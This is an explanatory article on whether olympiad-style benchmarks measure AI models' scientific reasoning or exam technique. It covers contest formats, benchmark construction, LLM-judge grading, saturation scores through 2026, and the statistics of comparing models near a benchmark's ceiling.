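# Do Olympiad-Style Benchmarks Measure Scientific Reasoning or Exam Technique, and How Saturated Are They?

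## What is an olympiad-style benchmark, and what is the dispute about?

An olympiad-style benchmark is a set of problems, taken from student competitions or newly written in the same style, that researchers use to score AI models. The competitions cover mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology at school and university level, and the best known are the international science olympiads. Each scored question or part of a question is called an item, and a model's result is usually the share of the available marks it earns.

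Olympiad-style benchmarks have become a standard test of reasoning for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. As of 2026, the best models score at or near full marks on many of them. Some researchers treat these scores as evidence that AI can reason about science, while others attribute them to exam skill or memory of past exam papers. Much of the disagreement depends on what the exams contain and how evaluators adapt them for AI models.

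### Competition formats

In mathematics, the main division is between final-answer problems, where only a number, expression or short phrase counts, and proof-based problems, where markers grade a complete written argument.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is the final-answer contest that AI developers cite most. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs it for students who did well in earlier rounds. Students have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Students at Harvard and MIT organise HMMT, a tournament with three individual tests each February, in algebra, geometry and combinatorics. Each test has ten short-answer problems and lasts 50 minutes. HMMT's *Testing Information* describes the problems as ranging from mid-AIME to national olympiad level.

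Top AIME scorers go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which consists of six proof problems over two days and nine hours. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has the same format. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, for a total of 42. About half the IMO contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve takes gold. Only a few of the more than 600 contestants solve all six problems in any year, and sometimes nobody does. The Putnam Competition, for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, has twelve problems worth ten points each. The median score is often zero out of 120, according to Northwestern University's *Putnam Competition*.

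The science olympiads differ in having a laboratory component. The *Statutes of the International Physics Olympiads* prescribe three theoretical problems, worth 30 marks, and one or two experimental problems, worth 20, with five hours for each exam. In the International Chemistry Olympiad (IChO), theory is worth 60 points and practical work 40. The IChO also sends out at least 30 preparatory tasks in January of the competition year, and a topic outside the standing syllabus may appear in the exam only if those tasks have covered it. Contestants therefore know in advance roughly which methods they will need.

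*Participation*, the International Biology Olympiad's guide for entrants, describes about 100 theory tasks, mostly closed-ended, and three or four laboratories. In a typical task from 2013, taken from a collection by the German institute Leibniz IPN, students mark each of four statements about the Mormyridae, a family of African fish, as true or false. A student who guesses has a one in sixteen chance of getting all four right.

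### One problem, marked two ways

One problem from the 2021 US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), a proof contest, was to find all integers $n \geq 1$ such that $2^n - 1$ has exactly $n$ positive divisors. An evaluator can turn this into a final-answer problem by asking for the sum of all such $n$. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) used this method for problems with several answers.

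For $n = 4$ the number is 15, which has four divisors (1, 3, 5 and 15), so 4 qualifies. For $n = 5$ it is 31, which has only two, so 5 does not. For $n = 6$ it is 63, which has six, so 6 qualifies. The qualifying values up to 64 are 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 32, which add up to 69; 64 itself does not qualify. A model can earn full marks by trying every case up to 64, guessing that the list has ended and entering 69.

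A proof grader would also want the reason why the list ends. Graders work from a rubric, a marking scheme that assigns points to stated steps, and Chen (2025), in *Guidance for problem captains*, gives an abridged one for this problem. The correct list, alone, earns 0 points out of 7. So does writing $n = 2^r m$ with $m$ odd and factorising:

$$2^n - 1 = (2^m - 1)(2^m + 1)(2^{2m} + 1)\cdots(2^{2^{r-1}m} + 1)$$

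The next step earns the first points. No two of these $r + 1$ factors share a divisor greater than 1, so their divisor counts multiply to give the divisor count of $2^n - 1$, which must equal $2^r m$. Since $2^r m$ is divisible by 2 only $r$ times, at least one of the $r + 1$ counts is odd. Only perfect squares have an odd number of divisors, so one factor is a square (2 points). But $2^m - 1$ is a square only for $m = 1$, and $2^s + 1$ only for $s = 3$, so $m$ is 1 or 3 (3 points). If $m = 3$, only $n = 6$ works. If $m = 1$, then $n$ is a power of two, and it works exactly when all the numbers in the sequence 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on that appear in the factorisation are prime. The sixth number in that sequence, $2^{32} + 1$, equals 641 × 6,700,417, so 64 and all higher powers of two fail (7 points).

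The jump from 3 to 7 is deliberate. Chen explains that markers traditionally give 5 to 7 points to a solution that essentially works and 0 to 2 to one that does not, so a total score is about seven times the number of problems solved. A contestant who scores 35 out of 42 has nearly always solved five problems rather than earned partial credit on all six.

In the spring of 2025, marking final answers and marking proofs gave very different results for the same models. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts graded leading models on the USAMO within hours of the problems' release. Every model struggled, including the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which matched top human competitors on final-answer contests such as the AIME. This gap explains why evaluators stopped trusting final answers alone, though proof scores have risen a great deal since.

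### From exam paper to benchmark

Building an olympiad-style benchmark starts with collecting problems. For *OlympicArena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) downloaded past papers from 62 competitions, converted them to text with software and had about 30 students extract 11,163 problems in seven subjects. For *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) instead wait for each new competition and run the models as soon as the problems are released, to avoid contamination, which is the presence of test problems or near copies of them in a model's training data.

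Benchmark designers must also decide how to handle figures. Huang and colleagues tested their problems with the original images, with captions written by another model, and with no visual information. Sun and colleagues rewrote geometry diagrams as text and dropped the problems they could not convert. Either choice can make the model's exam easier or harder than the one the students took.

Evaluators then prompt the model either to put a final answer in a marked box or to write out a whole proof. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they sample several. Balunovic and colleagues take four per question and average the results. Sun and colleagues take between 8 and 64 and report both the average accuracy and the accuracy of the majority answer. The same Gemini 2.5 Pro responses to the harder half of their English problems scored 58.4% by the first measure and 67% by the second. The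 mathematician Emily Riehl objects to a third practice, in which a model writes many solutions and submits the one it rates best. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* (2025), she compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the best solution.

Grading a final answer is mostly simple. Software converts the boxed answer into a standard symbolic form and tests whether it equals the reference. But on a 30-problem exam, a single misread fraction lowers the score by over three percentage points, so Balunovic and colleagues add an LLM judge, a language model that compares the answer with the reference, and check by hand wherever the two results differ. For proofs, two human experts independently mark each anonymised solution.

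Expert marking does not scale, so evaluators increasingly use LLM judges. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tests such judges against expert marks, on the 0–7 scale, for 435 model-written solutions to 145 contest problems. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* describes a procedure in which two judge models apply a human-written rubric and the lower score counts. In physics, *PhysElite* (2026) reports both an answer score and a process score. For the process score, three judges each split the model's derivation into steps and give each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and their marks are averaged. Human experts graded 800 responses as a check. Huang and colleagues, who tried step-by-step judging earlier, reported 83% agreement with human annotation. That level of agreement is good enough to separate a weak model from a strong one, but much less reassuring when two models differ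 by a couple of points.

The last step is to compare models' scores with people's, which produces the headlines about gold medals. Language models cannot do the experiments in physics olympiads, so a model's "gold medal" in physics covers only theory, and the gold line has to be adapted. *HiPhO* (2025) sets the line for the IPhO at the lowest theory score among students who won gold on the whole competition. A student with a modest theory score can win gold through a strong experiment, so this line may be lower than the one a theory-only ranking would give, but never higher. *P1-VL* (2026) gives the line for the 2025 IPhO as 19.7 marks out of 30. The Nordic-Baltic olympiad combines theory and experiment in one paper, and a model could earn at most 43.5 of the 72 marks in 2025.

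### Why evaluators turned to olympiads

Two earlier math tests had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored so near the maximum that the tests hardly separated them. In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, 8,500 word problems that a bright middle-school pupil can solve in two to eight steps, and researchers at Berkeley released MATH, 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. GPT-4 reached 92% on GSM8K in 2023. The best models' scores on MATH rose from about 5% at release to 94.8% in 2024, according to Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*.

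Harder collections followed, including OlympiadBench (2024), which had more than 8,000 problems in mathematics and physics. OlympicArena, released the same year, covered more subjects and criticized most existing tests for rewarding knowledge that models already had. GPT-4o, then the strongest model, scored 39.97% on it. By May 2025, Sun and colleagues considered even the AIME nearly saturated, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 92% on the 2024 exam. They created OlymMATH as a replacement, taking its 200 problems from printed books and magazines to avoid material available online.

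Besides being difficult, competitions had practical advantages. New exams appear every year, and the IMO's *Regulations* require proposed problems to be new and not used in another competition. Subject experts write the problems, and a jury from many countries checks them before the exam. Human scores are already available, so Balunovic and colleagues could compare their models with the top 1% of entrants, who scored 84.4% on the AIME and 66.8% at HMMT. The alternative is to recruit people, as *PhysElite* did with 15 prize-winning secondary-school students.

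Marking schemes are a more mixed advantage. The USEMO publishes its rubrics in full and the IPhO requires its host to publish proceedings within a year, but Balunovic and colleagues found that mathematics competitions typically keep their schemes private, so the study's graders had to write their own. Publication also has a drawback, because exams posted online with their solutions can end up in the next model's training data.

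The organisers' aims also made the exams look suitable. IPhO's *Syllabus* calls for problems that test "creativity and understanding of physics" more than mathematical virtuosity or speed. The IBO concedes that its older exams mostly rewarded memorising facts, but says most problems now test analysis and practical skill.

### Four readings of a high score

In this dispute, scientific reasoning means working from known facts, laws or axioms to a justified answer without being given the method. This includes mathematical reasoning. Huang and colleagues list eight component abilities, including deduction, induction, inferring the most likely explanation, and breaking a problem into parts. They call olympiad problems "ideal" for evaluating these abilities because, they argue, scientific discovery requires the same ones.

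That argument contains two claims. The first is that the exams exercise this kind of reasoning in a machine. This is a claim about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The second is that exam scores predict performance in research. This is a claim about predictive validity, the degree to which a score predicts performance on something else. A test can have construct validity without predictive validity.

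Riehl mainly objects to the second. She points out that an olympiad allows nine hours, while a research problem can take nine years. She also cites Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help" the research mathematicians there. His remark is a fair caution about eighteen-year-olds, but it applies less well to language models, because their training data includes much of the research literature he had not yet read.

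A high score could have four explanations. It may come from recall of the test problems, or very similar ones, in the training data. It may come from exam technique, which is skill that depends on problems having a guaranteed solution, a known set of methods and a short answer. The model may reason soundly, but only on short, well-posed problems. Or the score may reflect a general ability that extends to research. Each explanation implies different results when the test changes.

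| Main source of the score | New problems in the same style | Problems without the exam features | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Score falls | Score falls | Model fails |
| Exam technique | Score holds | Score falls | Model fails |
| Real but narrow reasoning | Score holds | Score holds | Model fails |
| General ability | Score holds | Score holds | Model succeeds |

A model may fit more than one row. It might recall a standard inequality, exploit the fact that AIME answers are integers, and reason through the rest, and the mix might differ between algebra and biology.

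"Research tasks" also covers two kinds of problem. A research-level question comes from current research, but the people who set it know the answer. An open problem has no known answer when the model receives it. AI systems have already solved some open problems, including several left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as Skuse recounts, so results for the last column of the table can be observed. Such successes would still not show that olympiad benchmarks measure research ability, because developers train models on much besides competition problems, and a system could become good at research for reasons that its olympiad score doesn't capture. For the score to have predictive validity, models that do better on the exams must also do better at research.

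## How close to full marks are the best models?

A benchmark can predict research performance only while models still get different scores on it. In mathematics and informatics, the leading models now get full or nearly full marks on the best-known contests. Results on the science olympiads are more mixed, and the same model's score can change a good deal from one year's paper to the next.

### Mathematics contests

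*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the latest account of MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, scored 97% on both the AIME and the February HMMT of that year. The AIME benchmark combines the year's two papers into 30 problems and the HMMT benchmark has 33, so 97% means about one wrong answer on each. A stronger model could score only slightly higher, and the MathArena group has retired both contests.

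Models took only a little longer to do well on harder final-answer problems. In August 2025 the group searched that year's competitions for problems that the best models could not solve. It found twelve that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GLM 4.5 each got wrong on all four attempts, and named this set Apex. Those four models therefore started at zero, and the best score has since reached 80%. The best score is 94% on a companion set of 48 problems, each of which at least one of the four models had got wrong at least once.

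Proof writing improved even faster. The best model available before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on that exam. On the March 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.5 earned 98.2% of the marks and GPT-5.4 earned 95.2%, or about 41 and 40 points out of 42. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 earned 47.0%.

Both models and people graded these proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a rubric for each problem from reference solutions, and the MathArena team rewrote most of the rubrics, some of which had ruled out small variations on valid approaches. Three model judges then marked every proof. If their marks were not close, each judge read the others' evaluations and marked the proof again. The lowest mark from the last round counted. Finally, the team reviewed every solution by hand. For the two geometry problems, where many models had produced pages of algebra, the reviewers trusted the judges to have found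 all the errors and mainly checked that each error lost the same number of marks in every solution.

The human review hardly changed the panel's marks, but individual judges were less accurate. Judging alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 66.1% to Claude Opus 4.6, whose final human mark was 47.0%, and 85.7% to its own proofs, whose human mark was 74.4%. Since it inflated a rival's mark more than its own, the problem seems to be leniency towards flawed proofs more than favouritism. All three judges put GPT-5.4 within a percentage point of its human mark. Near-perfect scores are therefore easier to trust than middling ones when only a language model has done the marking.

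The official graders of the December 2025 Putnam Competition also marked six sets of AI solutions from the MathArena group. They did this in the second round of grading, when they re-mark the best human papers. They knew that the solutions came from AI but not which model had written which. The best set came from DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, run with software that makes the model check and revise its own proofs. It scored 86%, enough for a place among the top three humans.

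AxiomProver, a different kind of system, eventually solved all 12 problems. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody needs to grade them. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, it solved eight problems by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. It took 110 minutes to solve the first problem, with a proof 652 lines long.

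### The perfect scores at the 2026 IMO

The best models scored 35 out of 42 points at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal but below the five contestants who scored 42. At the IMO in Shanghai in July 2026, seven of the 666 contestants solved all six problems. Two of the seven were on the United States team, which came second of 117 (MAA, *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO*, 2026). A gold medal that year required 29 points, and the median contestant scored 16.

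Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), were the first to announce full marks for an AI system at the 2026 IMO. Huawei's system is named Celia, and Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest of a family of three (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). According to the news agency AFP, companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu told AFP that nobody had intervened during the run and that it had sent the solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. In AFP's account, only Xiaohongshu's statement mentions official judging.

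Other perfect scores are unofficial. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models and reported on LinkedIn that each had scored 42. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose model was Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 scored lower in a second unofficial run, which Cline, the maker of a coding agent, reported in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). Two language models marked proofs from eight systems without knowing which system had written each one, and a third model settled disagreements. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42, Claude Fable 5 scored 41, Kimi K3 scored 35 and GLM 5.2 scored 21. The smallest model, Qwen 3.6 35B, scored 16, the same as the median human. Kimi K3's two totals differ by the value of a full problem, which is some indication of how much an unofficial IMO score depends on the set-up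 and the marking.

Cline's method was also generous. Each model made several attempts, and Cline calculated its total from its best mark on each problem. Riehl's objection to models that submit the solution they rate highest applies more strongly here, because Cline chose the attempts after seeing their marks.

The choice matters most for the claim in Cline's title. DeepSeek V4 Flash's best run cost 12 cents and scored 30 points, one above the gold line. It earned 21 points for three complete solutions and 9 for partial solutions worth 4, 3 and 2. Under the usual olympiad limit of 2 points for an unfinished solution, the run would have earned at most 27 and missed gold. DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro also scored 30, with the same three full solutions and 9 points of partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol's result doesn't have this weakness because it includes no partial credit, and Cline points to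 other groups that reproduced it.

### Informatics

Contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) write programs, which the organisers run against hidden test data, so no judge has to mark them. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a ranking by an AI evaluation company, showed Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra with full marks (100%) over three years of the contest as of 19 November 2026, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 95.1%.

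Each model worked alone in a sealed environment with the problem statement, a compiler and the sample tests, but no internet access. Unlike a contestant, it could not submit a draft to see its score. The 2026 problems appeared after developers had trained these models. Many models scored lower on them than on the other two years' problems, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 100% on these too.

The exam separates models below the top few better than any of the mathematics contests does. The 47 models on the list scored between 2.4% and 100%, with a median of 52.5%. Kimi K3, which scored 42 points in Das's IMO run, scored 48.9%. Some of the spread reflects how models use their output budget as well as how they program. Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 45%, used its whole budget on reasoning before writing any code on 13 of the 18 problems, and had to continue in a further step.

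### ScienceArena

*ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on theory only, using thirteen recent olympiad papers (seven in physics, five in chemistry and one in biology). The models date from December 2025 to May 2026, before the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families, so the best current models may well score higher.

The team converted the official papers into machine-readable form, and olympiad medallists checked the questions, figures, solutions, rubrics and mark totals. For nine of the papers, every model received only text, with the figures described in words. The other four were the 2026 papers of the IPhO, the IChO and the US and Nordic-Baltic physics olympiads. For these, the eight models that could read images received the original pages, and the other six received descriptions of the figures instead. The models answered physics and chemistry problems one part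 at a time, with their answers to earlier parts available.

Software marked the biology paper against its answer key, and an LLM judge marked the rest using the official rubrics. To calibrate the judge, two olympiad gold medallists in each subject jointly marked five older models' answers to the 2025 IPhO and IChO theory papers. Two Gemini models, acting as judges, came within one point of the medallists' total for every model on both exams, but only after the team had supplied the medallists' reasoning and added rules for known difficult cases. The judge may therefore be somewhat less accurate on papers that no medallist has marked, including all those from 2026.

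The judges are Gemini models, and Gemini models also lead the overall ranking, so the judges may favour their own family. Two results count against this. Gemini models took the top three places in biology, which was scored without a judge, and GPT-5.5 came first under a Gemini judge across the four papers that some models received as images.

| Exam (theory only) | Best score | Best, % | Lowest of 14 models, % |
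|---|---|---|---|
| US physics olympiad (USAPhO) 2026 | 150 / 150 | 100 | 88 |
| IPhO 2026 | 29.75 / 30 | 99 | 69 |
| IPhO 2025 | 29.45 / 30 | 98 | 63 |
| US chemistry olympiad (USNCO) 2025 | 97 / 100 | 97 | 72 |
| Chinese physics olympiad (CPhO) 2025 | 307 / 320 | 96 | 57 |
| IBO 2023 | 431 / 453 | 95 | 70 |
| Asian physics olympiad (APhO) 2025 | 28.5 / 30 | 95 | 68 |
| IChO 2026 | about 55 / 60 | 92 | 46 |
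| Indian chemistry olympiad (INChO) 2026 | 95.95 / 106 | 91 | 75 |
| Nordic-Baltic physics olympiad (NBPhO) 2026 | 59.2 / 72 | 82 | 37 |
| IChO 2025 | 48.95 / 60 | 82 | 43 |
| European physics olympiad (EuPhO) 2025 | 23.6 / 30 | 79 | 27 |
| Chinese chemistry olympiad (CChO) 2025 | 72.28 / 100 | 72 | 44 |

Six models from five developers tied for first on the 2026 IPhO, each with 29.75 marks out of 30. The identical totals suggest they all lost the same quarter of a mark. GPT-5.5 scored 29.75 every time Zhao and colleagues repeated the test, but Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 28.75, so its score in the main comparison seems to have been lucky.

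The same six models' scores on the 2025 IPhO ranged from 22.08 for GPT-5.5 to 29.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 35.82 on the 2025 IChO and 48.98 on the 2026 one. The models were the same in both years, so the difference must come from the exams and how Zhao and colleagues ran them. For the 2026 IPhO and IChO, they supplied images to some models and used a stricter version of the judge. A near-perfect score on one year's exam is therefore weak evidence that a model has saturated the competition.

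### Comparison with the students

The best human theory score at the 2025 IPhO was 29.2, just below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 29.45. The models' lead is wider in biology, where the top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 431 on the 2023 IBO theory papers and the human winner scored 395.4. Seven of the fourteen models beat the winner, and the other seven scored 358 or less. The biology papers therefore still separate stronger models from weaker ones, but they hardly rank the strongest. The models trail only in chemistry, where the human winner of the 2025 IChO scored 57.1 and the best model scored 48.95.

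The number of models that win gold depends on where the evaluator sets the gold line. Zhao and colleagues set the theory-only line for the 2025 IPhO at 23.4, which six of their fourteen models passed. *P1-VL* set it at 19.7 for the same exam, which would give eleven of those models gold. For the 2026 IChO, Zhao and colleagues reused the 2025 medal lines, so those medals would mean little if the 2026 exam was easier.

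The best-supported gold scores belong to an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It came out on 17 June 2025, before either exam, and human medallists marked its answers. It scored 24.1 on the IPhO, where the gold line was 23.4, and 36.71 on the IChO, where the line was 36.6. Both margins are under one mark, and losing a single part-mark on the IChO would have put it below the gold line.

### Why the science scores are uneven

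Chemistry scores are low mainly where the answer is an exact molecular structure. Across the fourteen models, Zhao and colleagues found scores of 86.6% on analytical chemistry and spectroscopy, 78.4% on physical chemistry, and 56.8% on inorganic and coordination chemistry. The score was only 34.7% on stereochemistry, which concerns the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space.

One 2025 IChO question asked for the main product of an Evans aldol reaction, a standard way of joining two molecules with a chosen spatial arrangement. Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised the reaction and explained it fluently, but treated the starting material as a simpler compound and put the attached groups in the wrong places. It scored 0 out of 15 for the arrangement and 0 out of 4 for the product.

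Part of this weakness may come from the answer format. Students draw the molecule, but the models had to describe it in words. The medallists often gave no marks for a vague description, even one with the right terms, because they could not work out which molecule it described. A model that had the correct structure but described it loosely would have scored the same as one that had the wrong structure.

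In biology, the models earned 91.4% on biochemistry and 64.3% on interpreting experimental data. This gap is consistent with models recalling biology better than they reason about it, but the second figure comes from only 14 graded answers, which may be one question given to 14 models. A better example is a question about how nutrients affect *Symbiodinium*, a type of alga. It had five true-or-false statements to check against the same experiments, and six leading models averaged 2.83 correct, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

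Scores vary less across the physics topics, from 74.1% in thermodynamics to 83.7% in modern physics. Errors there tend to come from a mistake early in the solution. In one 2025 IPhO problem, GPT-5 wrote detailed equations but missed that the total force in the system stayed constant, and the medallists gave it no marks on two successive parts. Topic alone can't explain the low scores at the European olympiad, where the best model scored 23.6 out of 30 and two models scored 8.2. If the 2026 Nordic-Baltic paper included experimental tasks, as the 2025 one did, the 82% understates how much of the theory the best model solved.

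How evaluators present a problem also affects the score. Zhao and colleagues tested four models on four exams, asking either for a complete solution at once or for one part at a time. Asking for one part at a time gave a higher score in all sixteen comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 242.4 to 302.1 out of 320 on the Chinese physics olympiad. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 31.15 to 41.68 on the IChO, enough to move from a silver medal to gold, but GPT-5.5 gained less than half a mark on the same exam.

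Even with the part-by-part method, results varied between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.44 on the Chinese chemistry olympiad in this comparison, about 15 points below its 72.28 in the main results. The uncertainty in the best score on the hardest exam in the set is therefore larger than the gap between most models ranked next to each other.

### Images and astronomy

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the models depended on figures. On twelve questions that required a figure, models scored 72.8% with the original image, 71.7% with a careful description of it and 49.9% with neither. A good description was nearly as useful as the image, except in chemistry, where models scored five points higher with the image.

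Models do worse on problems with several images. *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 1,000 olympiad problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics, with about three images each. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 50.5%, compared with 75.7% on OlympiadBench, where most problems have one image. On a sample of 52 problems, human experts scored above 80% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.1%. Scores improved when the researchers pasted all of a problem's images into one picture, so much of the difficulty lies in connecting separate images. The study dates from April 2026 and its best model is older, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

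Models also have trouble with pictures on easier problems. Dekoninck and colleagues gave models images of 168 problems from Math Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest for schoolchildren that people find much easier than the AIME. GPT-5.5 scored 94.9%, slightly below its 97% on the AIME, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.3%.

The closest evidence for astronomy is the astrophysics in ScienceArena's physics papers, where the fourteen models together earned 76.8% of the marks, the second-lowest share among the five physics topics. This is weak evidence of how the best model would do on an astronomy olympiad, which also tests observation and data analysis.

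### Saturation by field

The percentages in the table below are the best scores by any model. A contest counts as saturated if the best score is at least 97%, and as nearly saturated if it is 90% to 96% or if a model got full marks only with extra time. Contests with lower best scores still discriminate between the leading models. The physics, chemistry and biology scores come from models released by May 2026, so some of those contests may now belong in a more saturated category.

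| Field | Saturated | Nearly saturated | Still discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2026 (97), HMMT 2026 (97), USAMO 2026 (98), IMO 2026 (100) | Putnam 2025 (all 12 problems, with extra days), Apex companion set (94), Math Kangaroo 2025 (95) | Apex (80) |
| Informatics | IOI, three years to 2026 (100) | | |
| Physics | IPhO 2025 (98), IPhO 2026 (99), USAPhO 2026 (100) | APhO 2025 (95), CPhO 2025 (96) | EuPhO 2025 (79), NBPhO 2026 (82) |
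| Chemistry | USNCO 2025 (97) | IChO 2026 (92), INChO 2026 (91) | IChO 2025 (82), CChO 2025 (72) |
| Biology | | IBO 2023 (95) | |
| Several fields, multiple images | | | OMIBench (51) |

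## What can a test near its ceiling still tell apart?

Several models now score between 95% and 100% on the same short exams. Whether the gaps between them mean anything depends mostly on the number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. The aim is to estimate how often the model would succeed across the whole pool, and the standard error measures how far a test score typically lands from that figure. For a model with success rate $p$ that answers $n$ questions once each, the standard error is

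$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 95% on the 30-question AIME benchmark, the standard error is about 0.04, or four percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from 87% to 103%, even though no score can exceed 100%.

The formula fails completely at full marks, where it gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

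A model that solves a share $p$ of problems like those at the IMO gets all six right with probability $p^6$, which stays above 5% as long as $p$ is above 0.61. A perfect IMO score is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with failing up to 39% of similar problems. By the same calculation, a score of 30 out of 30 is compatible with failing up to about 10%. The Wilson interval, one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend, puts that limit at 11%.

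This matters for the claim that the model can solve IMO problems in general, but not for whether it solved those six problems.

### Comparing two models

Suppose one model solves 95% of problems and another solves 98%. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions an evaluator needs to detect a difference of this kind. When each model answers its own separate set of questions, the formula reduces to

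$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the statistical test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference four times out of five. Distinguishing 95% accuracy from 98% takes about 585 questions per model, but the AIME produces 30 a year.

Evaluators can use fewer questions by giving both models the same ones and comparing the results question by question. If both models find the same problems hard, much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out. In the best case, the stronger model solves everything the weaker one solves, they disagree on only 3% of questions, and about 254 questions are enough. If their mistakes are unrelated, pairing doesn't help and evaluators still need 585 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000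 pairs of models and found that pairing typically cuts the variance of the difference between their scores by about half.

A 30-question exam is far too short to separate models with similar scores. If two models were equally good, each question that only one of them got right would be equally likely to favour either. Five such questions would all favour the same model one time in 16, and six would do so one time in 32. Only the second probability is below the usual 5% threshold. By that standard, a model that scores 30 out of 30 on a single attempt is reliably ahead only of models that scored 24 or less.

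Averaging over repeated attempts makes scores steadier, but only up to a point. Wang distinguishes two kinds of noise, one from the choice of questions and one from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Averaging removes only the second, which is often larger. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant if the evaluator uses one attempt per question and doesn't pair the models' results by question. With pairing and averaging, two to four points are enough. MathArena's four attempts per question therefore make its scores steadier, but 120 answers to 30 questions are less informative than answers to 120 different questions.

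Linked questions cause the opposite problem, because a simple calculation counts them as more evidence than they are. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the simple calculation gave. The parts of a physics olympiad problem are linked too, since an early mistake can lose marks on several later parts. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

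Pairing also requires the result for every question, which not all evaluators publish. Stanford's AIMS Lab has released the responses to each of 1,734 items from the MathArena benchmark of Balunovic and colleagues. The lab's *MathArena Platform* has a further release that includes the 2026 USAMO.

### Why easy questions reveal so little

Psychometricians, who study the design of tests, have a simple model of how an item separates strong candidates from weak ones. The Rasch model gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

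$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, $P$ is one half. The information an item provides about ability is $P(1-P)$, which is largest at that point and shrinks as the item becomes easier or harder for the test-taker.

| Chance of solving the item | Information, $P(1-P)$ | Share of the maximum | Items needed to match one at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
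| 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 8% | 12.8 |

A harder test can therefore be much shorter. In the Rasch model, raising a score from 95% to 98% takes a 0.95-unit increase in ability. On a test where the weaker model scored 50%, the same increase would bring the stronger model to 72%. An evaluator could detect that gap with about 73 questions per model instead of 585.

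Researchers already discard tests and items that cannot separate models. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), a study of ways to improve models' reasoning, replaced GSM8K with a set of olympiad problems because the models were so close to GSM8K's ceiling that no method could gain more than a point or two. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) started with nearly 21,000 items and, before their analysis, removed the 8% on which every generative model had given the same answer.

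### Wrong answer keys

Land and Bikel were looking for mistakes in the answer keys. They used an extended version of the Rasch model with four numbers for each item:

$$P = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\text{ability} - b)}}$$

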